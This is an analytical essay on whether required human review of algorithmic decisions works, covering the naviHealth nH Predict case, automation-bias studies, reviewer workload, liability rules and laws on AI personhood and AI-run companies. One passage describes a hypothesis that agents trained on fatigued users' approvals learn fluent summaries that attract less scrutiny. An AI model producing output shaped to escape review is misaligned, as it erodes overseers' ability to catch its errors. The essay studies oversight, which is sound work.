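*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others demand "meaningful" human input. Green found that all of them assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests they often cannot. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to judge how reliable a system is.

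More recent evidence mostly supports this. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, though the loan evaluators in Irlenbusch's survey did correct bad recommendations. A law that only requires a person to be present doesn't distinguish between people who catch errors and people who miss them.

Green also argues that the duty can make matters worse. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who checks it, and when something goes wrong, blame falls on that official rather than on the managers who bought the system. SB 947 could have this effect. A dismissed employee who reads in its notice that a person corroborated the output may be less likely to bring a challenge, even if that person only glanced at a score.

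Ben Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person is little more than a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated process. Wagner distinguishes these from real human decisions by factors such as the time people have, their qualifications, their access to information and their authority to change the outcome. SB 947 gives the reviewer some authority and leaves the other factors to the employer. Article 26 of the AI Act covers competence and authority but sets no minimum time per case.

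### Proof before use

Green would require a government agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case and approve or reject it.

None of the laws in the table meets this standard. The AI Act comes closest. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders and health insurers, to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's rights before first using them. Most private employers are exempt. Deployers that are covered must describe their oversight measures but don't have to show that overseers catch errors. SB 947 requires nothing before use, and an employer can comply without learning how many mistakes its reviewers miss.

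A legislature could amend a law like SB 947 to require employers to run a seeded-error test before letting a system recommend dismissals, and to file the results with the Labor Commissioner. Inspectors could later repeat the test without warning. Employers could no longer comply by producing signatures alone, and the expected penalty for rubber-stamping would rise relative to that for real review.

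If the reviewers failed the test, the employer would have to justify the system without citing them as a safeguard. A poor system should then fail. A very accurate one might pass on its own record, and a legislature could then drop routine review while keeping human authority over the criteria, the appeals and the decision to switch the system off. Requiring proof beforehand therefore still works when the system is right more often than its reviewers, because it does not assume that review helps.

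A legal duty to have a person decide can delay the use of an accurate system, which harms the people whom the existing process treats wrongly. Showing that reviewers improve on a system that is 99.5% accurate can take about 2,000 cases in which the right decision is known, far more than the number of dismissals at most employers. Suppliers could assemble shared test cases, but each employer would still have to test its own reviewers and repeat the test after major updates. A legislature could start with large employers and public agencies, which make enough decisions to measure whether reviewers improve on the system.

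Public approval is harder to apply to private companies. Voters can remove a government that adopts a bad benefits system, but a company's employees do not choose its managers. A regulator could approve dismissal systems on the public's behalf, or the law could require the agreement of elected worker representatives. SB 947 already lets unions waive its protections in a collective agreement if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. A union with enough bargaining power could demand test results in return for the waiver.

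## Organising work so that reviewers can disagree with the system

A law can require a person to decide, but their employer still sets the caseload, deadlines and targets. An employer could comply fully with SB 947 and still make it bad for a reviewer's career to disagree with the system.

### The naviHealth targets

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth manages nursing-home stays for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of federal health insurance for older and disabled people. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million earlier ones and forecasts how many days the patient will need to stay.

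Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT obtained internal documents showing that in 2022 naviHealth expected its case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast. In 2023 the target was less than 1%, counted across all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days could stay for no more than 101 days in total. Ross and Herman's 2023 articles appear in full on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the series.

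The case managers were licensed nurses and therapists who gathered medical records, talked to patients and nursing homes, and decided whether to press for a longer stay or recommend that payment stop. One had 27 patients, including a man in his 80s with a forecast stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same forecast, their stays would total 459 days and the 1% allowance would be less than five days. One patient who caught pneumonia and needed another week would use up the allowance, unless others went home early.

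A forecast that was right on average would not have solved this. If individual stays varied around the forecast with a standard deviation of eight days, a case manager who approved exactly the right care for 27 patients would exceed the 1% limit by chance about 46% of the time. Shortening stays was therefore the dependable way to meet the target.

Former employees told STAT that staff who missed the target risked being disciplined or fired. naviHealth fired Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, in 2023 for missing performance goals that included length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Managers also tracked how many of each case manager's patients appealed, and told Lynch her number was too high.

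UnitedHealth told STAT that it did not use the tool or any incentive to deny care. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target drew on company-wide data, that supervisors weighed it with other measures, and that missing it only led them to look for the reasons. But one of the documents listed the target among an individual case manager's goals for the year, so an employee probably could not have ignored it.

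UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that the company's 2,000 or so "care coordinators", as it calls these staff, may approve care but not deny it. By the company's account, only its roughly 122 medical directors, all physicians, can deny care, and they do so without relying on nH Predict, although the software helps coordinators choose the date of each review. Even if all this is correct, the target discouraged coordinators from using their one power, which was to approve more days. Cases they did not approve went to a much smaller group of physicians. STAT reported that in 2021 a supervisor told staff that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager said the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

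### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91 and whose family paid for nearly a year of care after the insurer stopped paying. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

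The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records of coordinators' evaluations, pay and discipline going back to November 2017. The company must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgement, but it doesn't have to hand over the source code. An auditor could request similar records, since evidence of whom managers rewarded and disciplined is harder to sanitise than a statement of who decides.

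No court has yet ruled on what part the software played, and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly all of the allegations. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), magistrate judge Shannon Elkins gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Both dates may slip, because she postponed another deadline in September and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest.

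The complaint in the nH Predict case alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* identifies the complaint as the source of the claim, made in many reports of the case, that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how often the tool was wrong about the other 99.8%.

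### Why attention and skill fade

Even without a target, naviHealth's staff would have spent their days checking forecasts, which can weaken attention and skill over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies. The operator has to monitor a process that rarely goes wrong, though experiments had already shown that even motivated people cannot do this well for much more than half an hour. When something does go wrong, the operator must take over using skills they have rarely practised. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

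She also saw that training would not let an operator check a computer's reasoning in real time if the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which requires some other way of knowing what an acceptable result is.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extend this to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions and following plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can read them. After many harmless requests, the user stops reading closely, which Mitchell and her colleagues call approval fatigue. Over time, the user does less of the underlying work and loses the knowledge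 needed to spot a mistake.

They add that developers may unintentionally make this worse. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce confident summaries that attract less scrutiny. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, as the position paper reports no new experiment. The evidence for short-term fatigue is better, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

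Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts and the person is expected to have followed what it did. They also consider the objection that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, and reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that flexible agents will always meet situations in which users' needs conflict. That reply is weaker for narrow tasks in which a system already outperforms its reviewers. Errors in those tasks are rare, which makes review difficult because reviewers have so little to find.

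### Studies of professionals

Training in the use of AI does not reliably prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Half received sound advice throughout, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The group given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The trial was small and used written cases, so the size of the effect in a clinic is uncertain.

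Evidence on how AI affects doctors' skill comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that began using it to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The plausible range for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors were experienced, and the change took only a few months. But the study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

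Whether people see the system's answer before or after giving their own may matter less than many designers assume. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the AI then summarised where the two opinions agreed and differed. Clinicians who saw the AI's view first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Working with the AI raised clinicians' scores above the 75% they averaged with conventional resources alone, but not above the 90% the AI scored by itself.

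Reviewers also need a reason to care about the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee a system that graded students' tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses, or to make sure that borderline students got a fair grade. They wanted to know clearly what they were responsible for, understand better how the system graded, make a real contribution to the result, and have contact with other reviewers. The researchers did not measure how many grading errors anyone caught, so it is unclear whether meeting these requests would make reviewers more accurate.

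### Changing the reviewer's job

| Change | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on caseload | More staff, or fewer cases reviewed | Time per case falls as the queue grows |
| Reviewer's judgement recorded first | Almost as much time as deciding without the system | Reviewers leave first judgements vague or copy them from case to case |
| No penalty for time or disagreement | Managers lose a simple check on slow work | Outcomes bunch at the system's forecast, or overrides drop before appraisals |
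| Practice without the system | Staff time, and worse decisions if the practice uses live cases | Unaided accuracy falls from one test to the next |
| Rotation | Handovers and more trained people | Detection still falls during a shift |
| Seeded errors | Staff to prepare them and keep them from taking effect | Reviewers catch planted errors and miss real ones |
| A named person who can stop the system | Lost output and a standby process | Nobody has ever stopped it, even in a drill |

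A caseload limit has to come first, because the other changes all require reviewers to have time. The naviHealth case manager with 27 patients had as many as 40 in one recent week. In a 40-hour week, that increase cuts the time for each patient from 89 minutes to 60, including calls, meetings and paperwork. An employer can set the limit by timing a careful review and dividing the reviewer's working hours by that time. If hiring enough reviewers would cost too much, reviewing a third of cases properly is better than signing all of them without proper review, provided the employer discloses which cases nobody has read.

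Having reviewers record their own judgement first is harder to justify by accuracy alone, given the result from Everett and colleagues, but it can also help find the system's errors when the reviewer is less accurate than the system. Suppose a system gets 98% of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions right, a reviewer working alone gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 1,160 cases, which will include 180 of the system's 200 errors. Always accepting the reviewer's answer would reduce accuracy to 90%. If a second person instead examines each disagreement, they can concentrate on about 12% of the cases and have a chance to correct 90% of the system's errors. In practice, cases that confuse the system will often confuse the reviewer too, so the disagreements will reveal fewer errors.

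The main objection is that full judgements take more time. If a quick check takes two minutes and a full judgement takes ten, 100 cases take 200 minutes with quick checks and 1,000 with full judgements. Having reviewers record a full judgement first in a random tenth of cases, and quickly check the rest, takes 280 minutes and still shows whether they can think independently of the system. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that users may dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI.

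Removing penalties requires no new software, but managers lose a convenient measure of effort. They can instead have a colleague reread a sample of decisions without knowing what the system recommended. At naviHealth, by contrast, staff had to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm had projected, according to STAT, and a training document suggested answering a nurse's objections with "Why would this patient be any different?" An outsider could detect that kind of pressure by plotting the differences between actual and forecast stays. Recovery times vary, so a tall spike at zero would suggest that staff were following the forecast instead of the patient's recovery.

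Practice without the system matters most where people may have to take over. The US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often, after finding that they made more errors in manual flight. A hospital can have doctors practise on old cases with known outcomes, since it can't ask patients to accept a less accurate diagnosis to keep a doctor in practice. If people will never need to take over and can't beat the system even when well practised, the reason to pay for practice is to keep enough knowledge in the organisation to set the criteria and judge appeals.

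Airport security has long used rotation. EU rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from the screen. The X-ray machines also insert fictitious images of weapons into the stream, a seeded-error test that runs all day and gives each screener immediate feedback. Rotation suits short, independent judgements like these, but it works poorly for managing the care of nursing-home patients, because a new case manager would have to learn each patient's history again.

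Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a reviewer who misses planted errors a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could turn it into another performance target. An employer can reduce that danger by reporting results for a team and keeping individual scores out of decisions about pay and discipline.

Lastly, a reviewer who notices the same mistake ten times needs someone who can switch off the whole system that afternoon. Toyota's factories let any worker pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the problem persists. STAT reported that the executive in charge of naviHealth after the takeover admired Toyota's methods and applied them to cutting waste. But when employees complained in 2021 that the company was ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, a supervisor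 told them to keep documenting cases as well as they could. Organisations also need a fallback for when the system is off. For example, an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot switch off its benefits software without interrupting people's benefits.

### The moral crumple zone

Lynch said families screamed at her, and she told them she was only a messenger. A physician she did not control made the final decision, on a schedule that software had helped to set. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has a term for people in her position, "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what the system did, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

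A fatal crash in Arizona shows why the idea needs care. In 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been watching a show on a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about driver complacency and noted that it had cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly responsible because she could have braked, but she had no power to restore the second crew member.

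Responsibility should therefore match power. A reviewer should answer for skipping a file they had time to read. The manager who set the caseload should answer for the files nobody had time to read, and whoever chose the system's threshold should answer for the errors it produces. Writing this down in advance takes little effort, though senior managers may resist it. The rule has failed if investigators interview only the reviewer after a serious error.

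Blame also affects how often reviewers disagree. Suppose that wrongly overriding a system and wrongly approving its output do equal harm, but that a reviewer gets k times as much blame for a wrong override. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will override only if the chance that the system is wrong exceeds

k/(1 + k)

If reviewers are blamed equally for wrong overrides and wrong approvals, they have reason to override the system when they think its output is more than 50% likely to be mistaken. If a wrong override brings five times as much blame, that threshold rises to 83%, and reviewers will approve outputs that they think are probably mistaken. The blame for wrong overrides is likely to grow relative to the blame for wrong approvals as systems improve, because "the computer was right and you overruled it" becomes a more damaging charge. An employer who wants reviewers to use their judgement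 therefore has to protect honest overrides more firmly as the system gets better.

### What unions and crew rules protect

A case manager who objects to a target alone can lose the job, as Lynch did, but organised groups can refuse together. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. In February 2025 its members approved a six-year contract that keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers may introduce semi-automated machines if they agree staffing and protections with the union. According to news reports, the contract guarantees one added job for each new semi-automated crane.

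These terms mostly protect jobs. They put a person beside the machine but don't specify when that person may overrule it, how many alarms one operator can handle or what happens to someone who halts a crane. They do preserve the dockworkers' ability to stop the ports, the kind of influence Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. That protection will last for the life of the contract, even if automated cranes become safer than people. Shippers and their customers will pay for any efficiency the ports give up.

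Aviation's rule requiring two pilots at the controls comes closer to protecting judgement. Manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other rested. Pilots' unions, which also had jobs to defend, campaigned against the proposal. In 2025 a study published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. It cited fatigue, grogginess after waking, the risk of the lone pilot falling ill, and the loss of cross-checking. The last is an argument for disagreement, since part of the second pilot's job is to notice and challenge the first one's mistakes.

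The agency's finding puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the person, much as Green proposed for government algorithms. If a future cockpit can monitor the pilot and catch errors as well as a colleague does, the safety argument for a second pilot will disappear. The agency has said it will study such designs. The dockworkers' ban, by contrast, would stay in force until 2030 even if there were comparable evidence for automation.

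A union that wanted to protect judgement could bargain for the changes in the table instead of a minimum headcount. Caseload limits and a ban on disciplining employees for documented disagreement are easy to write into a contract, and a union representative can defend a member who relies on them. Both would have helped naviHealth's employees. A headcount clause would have given them more colleagues but left the 1% target in place.

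## Using liability and insurance

A union can protect reviewers who disagree with a system, but their employer has little reason to want that disagreement if the system's errors harm other people instead. Liability makes the employer compensate those people. In the review-cost model, this moves part of the external harm, H, into the employer's own loss, L. How much moves depends on which defences courts accept.

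### Fault and strict liability

Under a fault rule, an organisation pays for harm its system causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The insurer in the earlier example could spend $10 on review to prevent an average of $32 in losses, so dropping review would be careless.

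A court that knew all these figures could make the insurer keep genuine review under either rule, but in practice it may see only a signature. The table shows the insurer's average cost per claim, assuming that its system is wrong 2% of the time, every victim entitled to compensation receives the full $3,000, and a careless insurer must pay for all its errors. It also assumes that a token signature costs ten cents and catches no errors.

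| | Strict liability | Fault rule, court tests the review | Fault rule, court accepts a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $64.00 | $64.00 | $64.00 |
| Token signature | $64.10 | $64.10 | $4.10 |
| Genuine review | $42.00 | $12.00 | $12.00 |

If courts accept signatures as proof of care, the insurer can spend ten cents to avoid $60 in compensation. Under strict liability, a signature doesn't reduce what the insurer owes, and genuine review saves it $22 a claim. The insurer also pays for errors that careful reviewers miss, so it has a reason to buy a better system or leave difficult claims to people. Because the reviewer's conduct no longer determines whether the insurer pays, the insurer gains less by using the reviewer as a moral crumple zone.

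Neither a fault rule nor strict liability keeps a person in charge once the system is accurate enough. At the 0.5% error rate in the earlier example, human review costs more than it saves. Victims would still be compensated under strict liability if review were dropped, but they would get nothing under a fault rule, because dropping it would no longer be careless under Hand's formula.

Courts applying a fault rule can require more than a signature as evidence of human oversight. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents the abstract of a paper by Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta on Spanish and French law. The paper proposes four conditions for effective control: the person had the relevant information, understood how the system worked, could realistically contradict it, and had the power to intervene. A doctor with 1.2 seconds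 for each claim could hardly meet the third condition.

Silva Urdaneta adds that victims must still show that poor oversight caused their harm. This can be difficult even when the oversight was plainly bad. If careful reviewers catch only 30% of a system's errors, careful review would probably not have helped a given victim. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would award that victim nothing. Some courts instead compensate people for a lost chance, which here would mean 30% of the loss.

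Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* proposes basing legal duties on an organisation's choice to let an AI agent act without review, rather than on whether a person is nominally involved. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. But it covers injury, property damage and lost data, so it would not help someone wrongly refused a loan by a system.

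Even strict liability is a weak incentive if few victims seek compensation. Suppose that only 5% of the people the insurer harms recover their loss, the same share that Cigna expected to appeal. Review then saves the insurer $3.50 a claim but costs $10. Courts would have to award more than five times the harm to make review profitable. Lawyers rarely take a $3,000 case unless they can combine it with many others, and the people harmed may not know that software was involved.

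### How jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

Liability can also discourage professionals from using their own judgement. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality in a patient who died after a delay in treatment.

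The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned the AI's error rate. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

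Information about the AI's errors made jurors more lenient toward radiologists. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clears were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein says that people who know AI is fallible have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. Telling jurors the error rate is easy, but it may stop helping radiologists as systems improve, because jurors who hear that a system is right 99.5% of the time may have less sympathy for a radiologist who overruled it.

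This gives radiologists who want to avoid lawsuits a reason to act on everything the AI flags. Missing a real bleed can lead to a trial at which the AI's finding counts against the radiologist, while ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan rarely leads to one. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients suffer anxiety and discomfort from the extra tests, and that everyone pays through higher healthcare costs.

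Treatment decisions are less one-sided. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and analysed the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks. Each read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

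In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new samples of US and German adults in 2023, and with German doctors in 2023 and 2024. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions matter more there than jurors' would.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 |
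|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Both groups of Americans judged doctors most harshly for rejecting a standard recommendation, though the gap between accepting and rejecting it shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. The 248 German doctors also rated accepting standard advice higher than rejecting it, at 6.03 against 5.31. An oncologist can conclude that accepting advice that matches normal practice is safest. Rejecting an unusual suggestion from the AI offers no clear protection, even though the doctor is then giving standard care.

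These experiments used short written cases without competing expert witnesses or jury deliberation, and most real malpractice claims settle. Ratings of reasonableness are also not verdicts. But across the studies, disagreeing with the AI was rarely the safer choice legally. Every study starts with a patient who was harmed, as lawsuits do. Patients whom a doctor saves by overruling an AI have no reason to sue, so the doctor gets no legal credit for saving them.

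If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, this pressure may help patients. Tobia and colleagues expect it to grow as AI becomes more common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what they think is normal. Fault liability could therefore reward organisations at first for keeping a nominal reviewer, but later penalise any reviewer who disagrees with the AI.

### A safe harbour for reasoned disagreement

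A legislature could give professionals a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability if they meet certain conditions. For example, the law could stop courts from treating disagreement with an AI as evidence of carelessness if the professional had examined the case independently and recorded a specific reason for disagreeing before the outcome was known. A doctor who misread an obvious scan would still be liable.

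A second study by Bernstein's team suggests that the way a doctor reaches a decision can affect how jurors judge it. Penn State reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after. Assuming the groups were of equal size, the plausible range for this difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points. The researchers varied the workflow but not the law, so the effect of a safe harbour is unknown.

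The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so jurors rewarded the procedure rather than the result. A hospital could exploit this by having radiologists glance at each scan before opening the AI's report. A chatbot could also write a plausible reason for every disagreement. The protection should depend on evidence that the professional's unit catches planted errors. It should also cover agreement with the AI when the professional gives reasons, so that nobody gains by disagreeing for its own sake.

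When the AI is usually right, some patients will suffer from disagreements that a safe harbour protects. One solution is to protect the individual doctor and hold the hospital strictly liable. Patients would receive compensation, and doctors could disagree without risking their careers. The hospital would have a reason to find out whose disagreements improve results and to discourage other doctors from disagreeing, so the arrangement would preserve a doctor's authority only where using it helps patients.

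### Keeping responsibility with people

Organisations can also avoid paying by blaming the software. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, bars defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

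AB 316 does not create strict liability. The person suing must still prove whatever the law already requires, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or shares the blame with someone else. A company can therefore cite its reviewer's signature as evidence of care, or blame its supplier, which can blame the company in turn. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this division of responsibility among developers and users a "many hands" problem and argues that the EU's AI Act does not adequately address it. AB 316's advantage is that it works the same way however capable the AI becomes.

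Other states have approached the problem by denying AI legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property and be a party to a lawsuit. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, gave the example of a company that blames its self-driving car for a crash.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws denying AI legal personhood between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI from the definition of "person" in its state code, according to FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2, but Legilist's *HB 3546* lists no action after 21 April 2026. A Missouri bill failed to pass this year, according to Ungovr's *Missouri*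 (2026). In September a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any appointment of an AI system as a company's officer, director or manager. AI systems could not own property, and any assets they generated would belong to the people responsible for them. Owners or users would be responsible for any harm the system caused, which is close to strict liability. Another clause treats inadequate supervision as possible negligence, so courts would have to reconcile the two clauses. The bill has been in a House committee since October 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

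A ban on AI directors protects only formal authority. A company could appoint a person who approves whatever its software recommends, and the appointment would be valid. The ban would still give courts and regulators someone to question.

Tony Rost objects in The Regulatory Review that these laws permanently settle an open scientific question, whether AI can be conscious. He suggests that they expire after ten years, so that legislators have to look at the evidence again. AB 316 avoids the issue, since a court can refuse to let a company blame its software without deciding whether the software is conscious.

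### Companies run by AI

Existing company law may offer a way to create a business without human managers. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, but Fagan describes how someone might use a limited liability company instead. The founder would sign an operating agreement that binds the company to do whatever a program specifies, and then withdraw. A model statute that many states draw on would dissolve a company after 90 days without members, but Fagan notes this rule is not mandatory. He still thinks the law probably prohibits entities without human managers.

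Fagan's larger concern is AI without a traceable owner. An automated newsletter could keep collecting subscriptions and paying for its servers after every record of its owner had disappeared. Fagan would give ownership to the first person who gains access to such a system and takes custody of it. If nobody finds that worthwhile, the government or a charity could pay a bounty. Victims would then have someone to sue and the state would have someone to tax, but the new owner could leave every decision to the program. Fagan accepts that outcome because he expects human oversight to erode as machines outperform people.

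Delaware may soon openly permit companies run by AI. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes a draft law for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which an AI agent would manage without directors, executives or employees. A person or another company would provide the capital and have limited liability, except in cases such as fraud or inadequate capital. The scheme would begin as a 30-month trial, and a committee of state officials would decide which companies could join. The legislature returns in January 2027.

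Limited liability could undo much of what strict liability achieves. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents Claudio Zucca's argument that owners can split their activity among many thinly funded entities, because each costs almost nothing to create. If an owner keeps $5 million in one company, a victim with a $5 million claim can recover all of it. If the owner divides the money equally among 100 companies, the same victim can recover only $50,000 from the one that caused the harm. Delaware's minimum capital requirement would help only if it rose with the harm each company could do, or if it counted all of an owner's companies together.

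*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) opposes legal personhood for AI and recommends control by natural persons. One state's ban on AI managers may not achieve that, because American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about who runs it. If Ohio banned AI managers, AI-managed companies formed in Delaware could still do business in Ohio.

### What insurers can price

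Insurance turns the risk of an occasional large payment into a regular premium. If the premium depends on how well a company reviews its decisions, the company has a reason to improve its reviews. For a hospital with the figures from the review-cost example, a 2% error rate and $3,000 of external harm per error, expected claims are $60 per decision without review and $30 with it. An insurer could cut the premium by up to $30 in return for review that costs $10. At a 0.5% error rate, it could cut the premium by at most $7.50, so the hospital would save money by skipping review and paying the higher premium.

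An insurer that made human approval a condition of cover would have to decide what counts as approval. If it gave the discount for a signature alone, it would collect $30 and pay out $60. Unlike a regulator, it would lose money by failing to detect rubber-stamping, so it could require seeded-error tests before setting the premium. But it could also skip the tests, collect the premium and later refuse to pay because nobody had really reviewed the decision. If the company had little money, the victim would then get nothing. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the insurer to pay the victim first and recover the money from the company afterwards.

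Some insurers would rather not cover harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose policy has such a clause must bear the loss itself, which gives it more reason to be careful if it has enough money to lose. It may also have a new reason to add a token human reviewer, so that it can describe a loss as human error and claim for it.

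Rare harm is hard to price because insurers have little experience with it. An insurer that has observed 3,000 company-years without a certain kind of disaster can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about one in 1,000. For a $100 million loss, the fair premium could then be anything from almost nothing to $100,000 a year.

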